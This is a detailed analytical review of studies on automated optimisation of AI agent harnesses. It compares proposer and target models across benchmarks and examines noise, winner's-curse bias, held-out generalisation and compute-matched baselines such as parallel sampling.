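### How long an optimised harness stays useful

A harness part that makes up for a model's weakness becomes unnecessary when a new model no longer has that weakness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so the company's engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this tendency, so it didn't need the resets. The rule in Self-Harness that interrupts MiniMax M2.5 after 50 tool messages could also become unnecessary with a newer model.

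Fixes to the tools and code around the model should stay useful for longer. If a tool overwrites files, code that rejoins the parts will help any model that writes long documents in pieces. Hugging Face tried one of its intermediate harnesses, unchanged, on two other models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same family as the original model, gained 14.4 points, while Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra gained only 0.4. For Nemotron, the code that repaired malformed tool calls prevented crashes, but the prompt instructions made it do worse on tasks it could already finish. These models were all available at the same time, so the test is only weak evidence of how a harness would work with a later, better model.

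A harness tuned for one task can also fit another poorly. Yang and colleagues found that 20% to 40% of each harness named tools, paths or conventions of one programming language. They distilled the rest into ten general guidelines and tested them with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The guidelines kept the whole gain for Go and JavaScript, but only about half to two thirds of it for TypeScript, C++ and Java.

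Moving a complete harness to another language usually helped as well, in 18 of 20 cases. The worst case was the JavaScript harness on TypeScript, where the reported loss implies a score of zero, compared with 44.2% for the initial harness. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the lack of an instruction to check that the code compiles. But the initial harness had no such instruction either, so something else in the JavaScript harness probably caused the loss.

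The safest approach after changing the model is to remove each added part in turn and retest the harness. This is expensive for a large harness. One run on Hugging Face's 100 legal tasks costs $120 to $160, so checking ten parts just once each would cost at least $1,200.

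## Which models can improve a harness, and which models benefit

A harness search depends on the proposer's ability to write a better harness and the target model's ability to do better inside it. A before-and-after score combines the two, so a small gain could mean that the proposer wrote a poor harness or that the target model couldn't use a good one. To separate them, an experiment has to hold one model fixed and vary the other.

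### Comparing models as proposers

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) fixes the target model for each task. The proposer works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it can edit the target model's harness but not the tasks or the scorer. It chooses what to change, when to run an evaluation and which version to submit.

The proposer can read traces from the search set but gets only an average score from the validation set. It may request up to 100 evaluations on each set, covering that set's tasks at most four times. The benchmark also caps the target model's tokens, but not the proposer's computation.

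Each proposer's result is a normalised gain:

$$g = \frac{S(H^{+}) - S(H_0)}{1 - S(H_0)}$$

S(H₀) and S(H⁺) are the scores of the initial and submitted harnesses on the held-out set. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the proposer achieved, and is negative if the submitted harness is worse than the initial one.

On OfficeQA, a set of questions about business documents, the initial harness scored 34.1%, and the harnesses that Claude Opus 5 wrote scored about 78.3% on average. They gained about 44.2 of the 65.9 points available, a normalised gain of (0.783 − 0.341) / (1 − 0.341) = 0.67. From an initial score of 50%, the same increase would be a normalised gain of 0.88, because fewer points would be available.

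Five models each ran in three coding harnesses: OpenCode, mini-swe-agent, and the one made by the model's own vendor. With four tasks and three runs per condition, that makes 180 searches. The table shows each model's gains in mini-swe-agent and its average rank across the two harnesses that all five models used.

| Proposer | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GAIA | Average rank |
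|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 2.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 3.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 3.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 4.88 |

For seven of the ten pairs of models, the 95% interval for the difference in rank excludes zero. Opus 5 ranks above the other four models, Terra ranks below the other four, and the three in the middle are too close to order. Three runs is a small sample for estimating these intervals, but the gaps at the top and bottom are wide.

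The vendors' own coding harnesses gave no consistent advantage. They beat OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons, and beat mini-swe-agent in only 6 of 20, with one tie.

A harness can gain many points here and still not be excellent. With the same target model, an unmodified mini-swe-agent scored 73.4% on OfficeQA, so switching to ready-made software would have produced most of Opus 5's 44-point gain. On Terminal-Bench, unmodified OpenCode scored 60.7%, while the best proposer's harnesses averaged about 45%.

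Some of Opus 5's lead may also come from extra computation, which the benchmark does not penalise. In one of its OfficeQA searches, successive versions of the harness made three to six parallel attempts at each question. Its final harnesses for that task averaged 1.1 to 2.6 million tokens per question, depending on the coding harness, compared with about half a million for Terra's.

Ursekar and colleagues then ran the final harnesses with two other target models per task. When results were averaged over all three targets, the seven pairs that had differed clearly kept the same winners, and an eighth pair also showed a clear difference. That average includes the original target, so it is an easier test than using only the new models. The gains shrank on every task except GAIA, where the initial harness does nothing, so any working program counts as an improvement. Opus 5's gain of 0.67 on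 OfficeQA fell to 0.46 with Grok Build 0.1 and 0.17 with GPT-5.4 mini.

Only 7 of the 180 searches in this study requested full traces, and configurations that spent more of their actions reading results tended to gain less. This conflicts with the Meta-Harness experiments, in which access to traces made the biggest difference. Short summaries of each task's result may have been enough for these tasks. Nobody deliberately varied the amount of reading, so the pattern could also arise because weaker proposers needed to read more.

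### Whether other benchmarks agree

Two other benchmarks address similar questions with different tasks. *HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has each model build a complete harness and then revise it over ten rounds. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has each model improve one harness that must work for web research, office work and general assistance.

| | HarnessOpt-Bench | HarnessDev | Evo-Bench |
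|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | Simple working agents, and one stub | A stub that scores zero | A loop with a shell tool |
| Tasks | Documents, research, command line, general questions | Code, writing, data analysis, research | Research, office work, general assistance |
| Target model | Fixed for each task | The proposer itself, then Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Models compared | 5 | 6 | 9 |
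| Top model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The three rankings agree only roughly. A Claude Opus model came first in two and second in the third, where Opus 4.8 scored 45.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.3. But Sol was in the middle group on HarnessOpt-Bench, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly ahead of Qwen3.7-Max on HarnessDev and behind it on Evo-Bench.

HarnessDev's main ranking combines a model's ability to write a harness with its ability to use one, because each model runs the harness it has written. Opus 4.8 averaged 67.8 with its own harnesses, compared with 86.2 for hand-built ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ran Opus's harnesses instead, the score on SWE-Pro, a set of software repairs, fell from 69.3% to 33.0%. The harnesses may have suited only Opus, but Gemini may also be worse at these repairs in any harness.

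The ten rounds of revision give a clearer result, because they compare each harness with its own earlier version:

| Proposer | Gain on visible tasks | Held-out gain, run by the proposer | Held-out gain, run by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 | −10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.4 | 3.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13.9 | 1.4 | −1.1 |

The models that gained most on the visible tasks gained least on the held-out ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains are unstable and depend strongly on which model runs the harness.

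Evo-Bench fixes the target model to separate the ability to improve a harness from the ability to benefit from one. But it ran each search only once, which is a serious weakness because its top two models are half a point apart and repeated runs can differ by much more. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), where strong models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4 mini, three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code averaged 66.9%, 87.0% and 82.9%.

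The choice of tasks may also have helped some models. Huang and colleagues selected tasks on which better harnesses tend to score higher. To identify these tasks, they used 12 harnesses that GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 5 had produced in earlier searches. Three of these models took the top three places in the ranking, and the fourth, Sonnet 5, was not ranked. Those three may well be the best proposers, but the tasks could also favour the kind of harness they write.

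Most of the improvement on Evo-Bench came from web research, where Sol raised the score from 11.7 to 44.5. The initial harness had no dedicated web-search tool, and Sol built one, along with a tool that cleans up web pages. The office score rose only from 38.4 to 41.6. On the 64 general tasks, Sol's harness scored 59.4 and the hand-built harness 56.3, a difference of two tasks.

### Which target models benefit

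*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from AHE's, tests seven models as proposers and six as targets. The target attempts tasks in batches, and the proposer revises the harness after each batch. Each task is scored only once, before its trace can influence the harness. The proposer can edit skills on all three benchmarks, and prompts and memories on one.

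Lin and colleagues compared proposers by averaging each one's gains over three target models. The best and worst proposers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and their ranking changed between benchmarks. Qwen3-235B was best on SWE-bench Verified and worst on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. On SkillsBench, the small Qwen3.5-9B produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one SkillsBench task, Opus as the target model had been leaving out a required filter. Both proposers' skills gave it the same steps, which fixed the error.

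HarnessOpt-Bench, which this seems to contradict, let proposers rewrite the whole program and test many versions. Here they had only text to edit, and the average gains were small, which left little room for proposers to differ. SkillsBench also seems to have only 86 tasks, judging by the percentages, so Qwen3.5-9B's lead over Opus is little more than one task per target model. The study is good evidence that a small model can write useful notes, but not that it can redesign a harness.

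The differences between target models were larger. The table gives each model's pass rate with the initial harness, then with the best of three proposers.

| Target model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% → 8.0% | 3.6% → 4.6% | 0.0% → 5.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% → 40.0% | 25.0% → 29.3% | 4.7% → 5.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% → 42.0% | 28.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 7.0% |
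| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% → 68.4% | 42.4% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% → 76.0% | 54.0% → 57.2% | 24.4% → 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% → 76.8% | 61.0% → 64.6% | 25.6% → 31.4% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-level models benefit most, while weak models benefit little and strong ones have less left to gain. The SWE-bench Verified results fit this well, but the SkillsBench results fit it less well. On SkillsBench, the weakest and strongest models both gained 5.8 points, and Opus still failed most of the tasks, so it had room to improve. Each reported gain is also the best from three proposers, which makes it somewhat larger than a typical gain.

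The traces help explain why weak models gain little. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its rollouts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. Sometimes it identified the right skill but put the loading request inside a larger command, which the harness did not recognise. When it loaded a skill, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus, as graded by another model. It also followed the instructions less closely as a task went on. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them only 35% of the time, so failure to load skills is only part of the problem.

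### Small models in specialised harnesses

A harness can also restrict what the model does, which requires less of the model than a skill file does. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven routine business tasks, such as checking attendance records and refactoring code. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the proposer, and three small open-weight models were the targets.

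On a budget-approval task, the generic harness left Gemma 4 26B to plan the work and choose from a large set of tools. The optimised harness gave it a fixed plan and fewer tools, and blocked duplicate messages to the same person. The block works whether or not the model follows instructions. Gemma's score rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, just above the 97.3% that Gemini scored in the generic harness.

The table gives averages over the seven tasks. Each score comes from held-out examples, with three runs.

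| Target model | Score, generic harness | Score, optimised harness | Cost per example, generic → optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | not tested | $1.735 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.4% | 80.2% | $0.043 → $0.071 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 26.9% | 74.8% | $0.085 → $0.064 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5% | 25.0% | $0.110 → $0.099 |

Gemma in its optimised harness reached about 89% of Gemini's score at 4% of the cost. It scored higher than Gemini on three tasks, but much lower on managing a website (45.6% against 76.7%) and refactoring (65.0% against 86.1%).

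The headline saving of 90% compares the cost of the two models' tokens at API prices, and it comes from Gemma being the cheaper model. The harness made Gemma more expensive to run, but also good enough to use on some tasks. One task, monitoring stock levels, accounts for almost half of Gemini's total cost, but the saving is at least 87% on every task.

The saving excludes the cost of the search, which had a budget of $20. Yang and colleagues calculate that a user would recover this after 13 runs on average. But they ran three searches for each model and task and kept the best, so $60 is a fairer figure. On the budget approval task, switching to Gemma saves about 20 cents per run, so recovering $60 would take roughly 300 runs. Gemini also kept its generic harness, and an optimised one might have raised its score or reduced its cost.

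Less capable models were harder to optimise. Gemma gained 48.8 points, while Ministral gained 15.5 and did not improve on four of the seven tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model itself has to do some of the difficult parts of a task, such as understanding a web page well enough to write tests for it. This agrees with the results for Qwen3-32B, but there were only three target models, and most of the evidence for the trend comes from Ministral.

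Yang and colleagues also tried a cheaper proposer, Gemini 3 Flash. The same budget allowed more iterations, but the diagnoses and final harnesses were worse. The paper gives no figures for this, but the result supports HarnessOpt-Bench's finding that the choice of proposer matters when the proposer can edit code.

### Helping a weaker model and improving oneself

When Gemini writes a plan for Gemma, a strong model puts some of its own ability into a weaker model's harness. This can make an agent much cheaper, but it doesn't show that Gemini can improve itself. The extreme case is the ALFWorld program that never calls the target model. In that test, Ding and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer and target models as small as 0.8 billion parameters.

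In self-improvement, the same model improves the harness and runs in it, as in Zhang and colleagues' Self-Harness. In HarnessDev, models running their own harnesses gained 1.4 to 4.4 points on held-out tasks. In one of Evo-Bench's extra tests, GLM-5.2 improved its own harness and raised its score from 38.0 to 48.4. These results show that a model can improve its own performance without help from a stronger one, although the Evo-Bench result comes from a single search.

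Recursive self-improvement also requires the improved system to become better at making the next improvement. None of the five studies in this section tests that. GLM-5.2 improved the harness it used to attempt tasks, but it made those improvements while running in a separate harness that Huang and colleagues kept fixed. In HarnessDev, the models likewise did their development work in Claude Code or Codex, not in the harnesses they had built. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer, because each new agent can then edit its own code.

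HarnessOpt-Bench gives some indirect evidence about such a loop. From November 2025 to July 2026, successive releases of both Claude Opus and GPT were better proposers, producing larger gains. But those improvements came with new models rather than from a harness search. Switching the proposer's own harness from a shared one to the vendor's had no consistent benefit.

Gains also shrank as the initial harness improved. On GAIA, the average normalised gain was 0.31 starting from a stub, 0.16 from OpenCode and 0.02 from a working research agent. On Terminal-Bench, it also fell from 0.31 to 0.02. These were separate searches with a fixed budget, so they don't rule out faster progress from a proposer that improves along with its harness. Such a proposer would still have to overcome the same decline.

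## Testing gains on new tasks and against equal computation

When an optimised harness scores higher than the initial one, the natural conclusion is that it is a better harness. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The difference is too large to be noise.
2. It does not come from extra attempts, which anyone could make with the initial harness.
3. It holds on tasks that the search never used.

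Few studies in this field check all of them. Meta-Harness's 1.7-point lead over Terminus-KIRA on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a good first example because it is well known and small.

### How large a lead can be luck

If a harness attempts each of the 89 tasks once and solves 75% of them, the standard error of its score (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is √(0.75 × 0.25/89), or 4.6 percentage points.

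This figure includes the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark, and much of that cancels when two harnesses attempt the same tasks. In a paired comparison, only the tasks on which the two harnesses get different results add noise:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{q - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

Here q is the share of tasks with different results and Δ is the true difference between the harnesses.

A realistic value for q comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which ran twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The spread of those scores implies that two runs of the same agent usually disagree on something like 10% to 30% of the tasks. A temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable,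 did not help. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then reached different solutions.

With q at 20%, the standard error on 89 tasks is 4.7 points for one attempt per task and 2.1 points for five. Even with five attempts per task, the scores of two equally good harnesses would differ by 1.7 points or more about 40% of the time. AHE's gain of 7.3 points, from two attempts per task, is about twice its standard error of 3.4 points. That makes the gain harder to attribute to chance, though allowing for how AHE chose its final harness could weaken this conclusion.

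Results on single tasks are far less reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which a new configuration seemed to gain 0.300. In repeat runs, both configurations scored 0.800 every time.

### Why the best of many candidates looks too good

A search also adds a bias, because the harness with the highest score tends to be one that was lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of this effect. In simplified form, for K candidates, it is

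$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{e^2}{s^2+e^2}\;\kappa_K\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

where e is the standard error of one candidate's score, s is the spread of the candidates' true quality, and κ is the average value of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen.

Suppose a search runs each of ten harnesses once on each of 89 tasks. On the assumption above, e is about 3.4 points. If all ten harnesses are equally good, s is zero and the winner's score is about 5 points too high. If their true quality varies as much as the noise does, the winner leads the average harness by about 7 points, and half of that lead comes from luck.

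Lee and colleagues reran the winning harness for the leaderboard. This removes the part of the bias that comes from lucky rollouts, but the harness may still happen to suit those 89 tasks, which only testing on new tasks can reveal.

Hu and Tang measured the bias in a simpler setting, where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school maths problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set. A separate set of 600 items gave a good estimate of true accuracy. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. With 64 items, the closest to the size of Terminal-Bench, the bias that built up during the search was about 7 points.

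It was worst when there was little left to improve. Starting from an already competent instruction and using 16 items, a newer model's loops reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. On the 600 items, accuracy had changed by −2.2 and 0.0. GEPA's validation scores had the same problem. On the bank requests, 16 validation items put its gain at 18.8 points when the real one was 1.2. (Agrawal and colleagues report GEPA's published results on separate test sets, so this does not undermine them.)

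Stricter acceptance rules did not help. Two of them ended about 2 points below the simple rule of keeping whatever scores better, though neither difference was clearly more than chance. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so a held-out set of this size can expose a large false gain but can't confirm a small real one.

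These experiments involved prompts and fixed scoring rules, not agents. Hu and Tang expect random rollouts to make the bias larger, other things being equal. For agents that learn as they go, results also vary with the order of the tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), shuffling the order turned an expected gain of 1.5% into a loss of 4.5% for agents that keep a written memory.

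### Repeating the whole search

Running the final harness several times shows how reliable that harness is, but another search with the same optimiser might produce a much worse one. The Airbnb paper *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the optimiser itself. It divides each benchmark's tasks into search, validation and held-out sets in four ways, and runs each optimiser up to four times on each division.

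Besides the average held-out gain, they report the average for the worst of the four divisions and the share of searches that gained anything. Their main measure, RelLift95, estimates what an unlucky user would get from a fixed budget:

1. Divide the budget by the average cost of a search to get N, the number of searches the user can afford.
2. Draw N of the completed searches at random, allowing repeats.
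3. Pick the one with the best validation score and note its held-out gain.
4. Do this 5,000 times and take the 5th percentile of the gains.

An invented example shows why this can differ so much from the average:

| Search | Validation score | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | −5 |
| 2 | 70% | +12 |
| 3 | 66% | +8 |
| 4 | 64% | +3 |

The average gain is 4.5 points. But a user who runs two searches has a 44% chance of drawing search 1 at least once, and will then choose it for its validation score, so RelLift95 is −5. If search 1 had scored 60% on validation and the user had run three searches, RelLift95 would be +3. RelLift95 is higher for optimisers whose validation scores reliably predict the gain.

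The experiments used BFCL, a test of multi-step function calling, and the retail and telecom customer-service tasks from TAU2-bench. The held-out sets had 600 tasks for BFCL and 74 each for retail and telecom. A TAU2-bench task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. GPT-5.4 mini was the target model, Claude Opus 4.7 was the proposer, and the initial harness was LangChain's DeepAgents.

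PRISM, the optimiser that Zhao and colleagues designed, groups failures by cause and decides whether to fix each group in the prompt or in middleware. The table gives the average gain in points for the versions that could edit both the prompt and middleware, with RelLift95 in brackets.

| Optimiser | BFCL | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 14.2 (12.0) | 14.9 (10.1) | 10.1 (7.8) |
| MIPROv2 | 7.6 (6.1) | 8.3 (7.1) | 7.3 (3.3) |
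| BetterHarness | 10.8 (9.1) | 3.2 (−1.2) | 0.3 (−8.1) |
| GEPA | 5.3 (3.7) | 1.4 (0.7) | 4.4 (0.7) |

BetterHarness, a simple method that edits one harness and keeps each improvement, found the best individual harnesses on both customer-service sets, with gains of 23.0 and 20.3 points. But on its worst division it lost 13.5 points on each set, and only a quarter of its telecom searches gained anything. A paper that reported only its best search on each set would make it look like the strongest method.

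Freedom to write any middleware seems to be part of the reason. The other optimisers could use middleware only to correct a malformed tool call, to reject a call with an explanation, or to block a call until the agent had taken some required step. When Zhao and colleagues removed this restriction from PRISM, its average gain on the retail set fell from 14.9 points to 4.7.

RelLift95 is uncertain because it is estimated from at most 16 searches. For PRISM on the retail set, the 95% interval for RelLift95 runs from 5.4 to 21.6. On telecom, PRISM's middleware version had a RelLift95 of 7.8, against 2.0 for the prompt-only version, even though it added no middleware and so produced the same kind of harness. Zhao and colleagues also excluded any search whose final harness crashed or exceeded its limits on more than half of the search tasks. They treat these as infrastructure failures, but some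 may have been bad harnesses, which the measure should count.

Still, this is unusually good evidence that a search can produce gains that hold up under repetition and on new tasks. It does not show whether extra attempts with the initial harness would have done as well. Every optimiser had the same number of rollouts for its search, but the initial harness was never given those rollouts as extra attempts at the held-out tasks.

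### The same computation without a search

Wang and colleagues made that comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. They gave four methods a budget of five attempts per task, all starting from the same minimal harness with one shell tool:

- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts in the initial harness and submits one of them.
- **Sequential refinement** also keeps the initial harness, but each attempt starts with a summary of the previous one.
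- **Harness evolution** revises one harness for all the tasks over five rounds. Wang and colleagues used AHE for this.
- **Harness scaling** gives each task its own harness and revises it after every attempt at that task.

The comparison was run once without the benchmark's tests and once with them. Without tests, the model itself chose the best of the parallel attempts, and the other methods submitted their last attempt or used their last harness. With tests, every method could check which attempts had passed. The table gives averages over the three models.

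| Method | No tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, initial harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | not reported |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, parallel sampling gained 4.1 points and harness evolution lost 0.8. The loss is well within the noise, since the same initial harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one part of the study and 56.9% in another, even though each figure is an average of two runs. The 4.9-point gap between the two methods is probably real, because the standard error of a difference averaged over three models should be about 2 points.

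When an agent has no way to check its work, making five attempts and choosing between them uses computation better than running five rounds of AHE. GPT-5.4 did particularly badly, with its score falling from 75.3% to 69.7% after its harness was revised without outside feedback on what was going wrong.

The pass@1 column is a much less fair comparison. Parallel sampling's 82.0% is the share of tasks on which at least one of five attempts passed the hidden tests, so its pass@5 is identical. This score relies on using the hidden tests to pick the answer, and a user with a new task has no such tests. Harness evolution's 69.7% is the score of a single attempt in the finished harness.

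Pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, allows a fairer comparison. It was 82.0% for the initial harness and 79.0% for harness evolution, so revising the harness between attempts did not solve more tasks than retrying with the initial harness.

A second objection is that a harness is reusable. Parallel sampling needs four extra attempts on every future task, whereas a search runs only once. Five rounds on 89 tasks take 445 rollouts, so if the two methods gave the same gain, the search would use fewer rollouts overall after about 111 new tasks. A user could also combine them by making several attempts in the better harness. This is a strong argument for optimising harnesses in principle, but it holds only if the harness is better on new tasks.

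### The held-out test on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 search tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 held-out tasks. AHE ran on the search tasks with their tests, and results on the validation tasks determined which harness to keep.

| Target model | Initial harness | After harness evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
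| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

When AHE searched and was scored on all 89 tasks, its average pass@1 rose by only 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that harness evolution overfits severely to its search tasks, but that seems too strong, because there was little gain that could fail to carry over to new tasks. A simpler reading is that this search found few improvements.

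The test is also small. With 34 tasks and two runs, the changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini amount to about one rollout each. Even the average over three models has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of 3 or 4 points. Ten validation tasks are also very few for choosing between harnesses.

The search was also weaker than in AHE's original experiment. Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds with two rollouts per task, while Wang and colleagues ran five rounds with one. They also disabled AHE's web research to measure only what the search learns from its own results, so they did not test the complete method.

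They repeated the experiments with Opus 4.6 and a budget of ten rounds. The held-out score went from 63.3% to 63.0%, so the five extra rounds did not help, though each harness still had only one rollout per task.

The edits suggest why gains might not carry over to new tasks. AHE's proposer began with general rules, such as producing the required files early, and then added middleware that enforced them. Harness scaling mostly stored facts specific to individual tasks. For example, after two failed attempts to build the CompCert compiler, the new harness specified the right version of the Coq proof assistant and a longer time limit, and the third attempt passed. Such notes save time on tasks the agent could nearly do already, but some hard tasks stayed unsolved whatever the harness contained.

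### Why other teams find gains on new tasks

Other held-out results are more positive, including AutoSaddler's gains of 9 to 10 points on three benchmarks. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, a different team from those behind Self-Harness and DarwinX) provides the most useful comparison because it tested AHE as well as its own method. Both searches used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the other 450 were held out. GPT-5.4 filled every role, with extended reasoning switched off.

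The initial harness scored 51.6% on the held-out tasks. AHE reached 54.7% after 20 rounds and HarnessCompass reached 60.4% after five. HarnessCompass runs the search tasks three times per round, so it used about three quarters as many rollouts as AHE despite running a quarter as many rounds. AHE's gain of 3.1 points could still be due to chance, which is consistent with the flat result on Terminal-Bench. HarnessCompass's gain of 8.8 points is about 40 tasks, which is hard to explain by chance.

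Much of that gain seems to come from a rule against edits that name a particular task, test or piece of a project's code, or that react to words found only in certain tasks. A version with little more than this rule reached 58.4% on the held-out tasks after two rounds. When Zhang and colleagues added the agent's own reports of what was hard about using the harness, the score on the search tasks rose from 62% to 66%, but the held-out score fell to 55.8%. Adding a step that merges edits raised the held-out score to 60.4%. They ran only one search per version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain.

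Besides using a different method, HarnessCompass had 13 times as many held-out tasks as the other study, so it could detect a smaller gain. It also had more room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort scores about 75% in almost the same minimal harness, and the AHE harness from Terminal-Bench added only 0.4 points. A harness that makes the model test its work may partly replace checks that a reasoning model makes anyway.

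The result from Zhang and colleagues supports the claim that a search can find improvements that hold on new tasks. But they did not compare their harness with parallel sampling, so it is unclear whether the same computation would have gained as much without a search.

### Harnesses adapted to one game

In another part of their study, on long games, Wang and colleagues compared sequential refinement with harness scaling, and harness changes did beat repeated attempts. The aim there was to do well at the game being played, so the gain did not need to carry over to new tasks.

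ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal. Each level's score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a person:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 0.25 for the level, and one that doesn't finish the level scores 0. Later levels count for more.

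The experiment covered the 25 public games, with a limit of 2,000 actions each. It used VISTA, a harness for visual games that lets the agent keep notes on what it has learned. In the fullest version, the agent could also write skills, tools and hooks (rules that run automatically after some event) while it played.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex, unchanged | 44.3 | 4.6 |
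| VISTA without notes | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA with notes, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Wang and colleagues report an improvement of about 80% by comparing the last row with VISTA without notes. Against VISTA as its makers designed it, the gains are 18.2 and 12.3 points, still far larger than any gain on Terminal-Bench. Each version seems to have been run only once on each game, and individual scores vary widely. But the fullest version beat VISTA without notes on 19 of the 25 games with Opus and 18 with Terra, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance.

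Tools helped Terra in a game where the player has to match small symbols, which it kept misreading. With notes alone, it spent over 1,300 actions trying combinations on the second level and never finished it. With tools, it wrote a short program to read the exact pixels and another to compare symbols in every rotation and reflection. It then solved the second level in 32 actions and all six levels in 256. In a sliding-tile game, Opus wrote a program that searched for the shortest solution, and finished the last level in 20 actions, compared with 159 for a person.

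These examples also show a limit of the comparison, which gave the methods equal numbers of actions but not equal computation. The budget counts only moves in the game, so an agent can run programs that do a great deal of searching without using any moves. This searching can raise the score, which measures efficiency in actions. With Opus, levels completed rose from 4.5 to 6.2, out of an average of 7.3.

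The second set of games, from EdgeBench, has a fairer budget. The agent has 12 hours to write a program that plays a game such as NetHack or manages a simulated theme park, and it can submit new versions for scoring during that time. With harness scaling, a second agent revised the harness after every three submissions or two hours, and the time spent on revisions counted towards the 12 hours.

Over five games, Opus 4.8 scored an average of 54.7 with harness scaling and 48.3 with sequential refinement. GPT-5.4 scored 49.8 with harness scaling and 45.9 with sequential refinement. This is weaker evidence than the ARC-AGI-3 results. Most of GPT-5.4's gain came from the theme park game, and its average gain on the other four was only 1.4 points. Each score is an average of two runs.

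### When changing the harness might pay off

Wang and colleagues propose three conditions under which harness evolution should work, and Terminal-Bench meets none of them well.

Tasks for testing harness optimisation should be hard enough to leave room for improvement. On Terminal-Bench, strong models already solve around 70% of the tasks with one shell tool, and may be unable to solve the rest with any harness. The tasks should also be unfamiliar, so that success depends on adapting to them. A model has probably learned to use a command line during training, but it has not learned the rules of a new puzzle game. Finally, the environment should give detailed and reliable feedback. A game shows the result of every move, while a Terminal-Bench task gives only a pass or fail at the end.

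These hypotheses are sensible, but the experiments can't show which conditions matter, because Wang and colleagues chose the games for meeting all three. HarnessCompass had plenty of room for improvement, but its gain of almost 9 points came on ordinary Python repairs with pass-or-fail tests, which suggests that unfamiliar tasks and detailed feedback help but aren't necessary.

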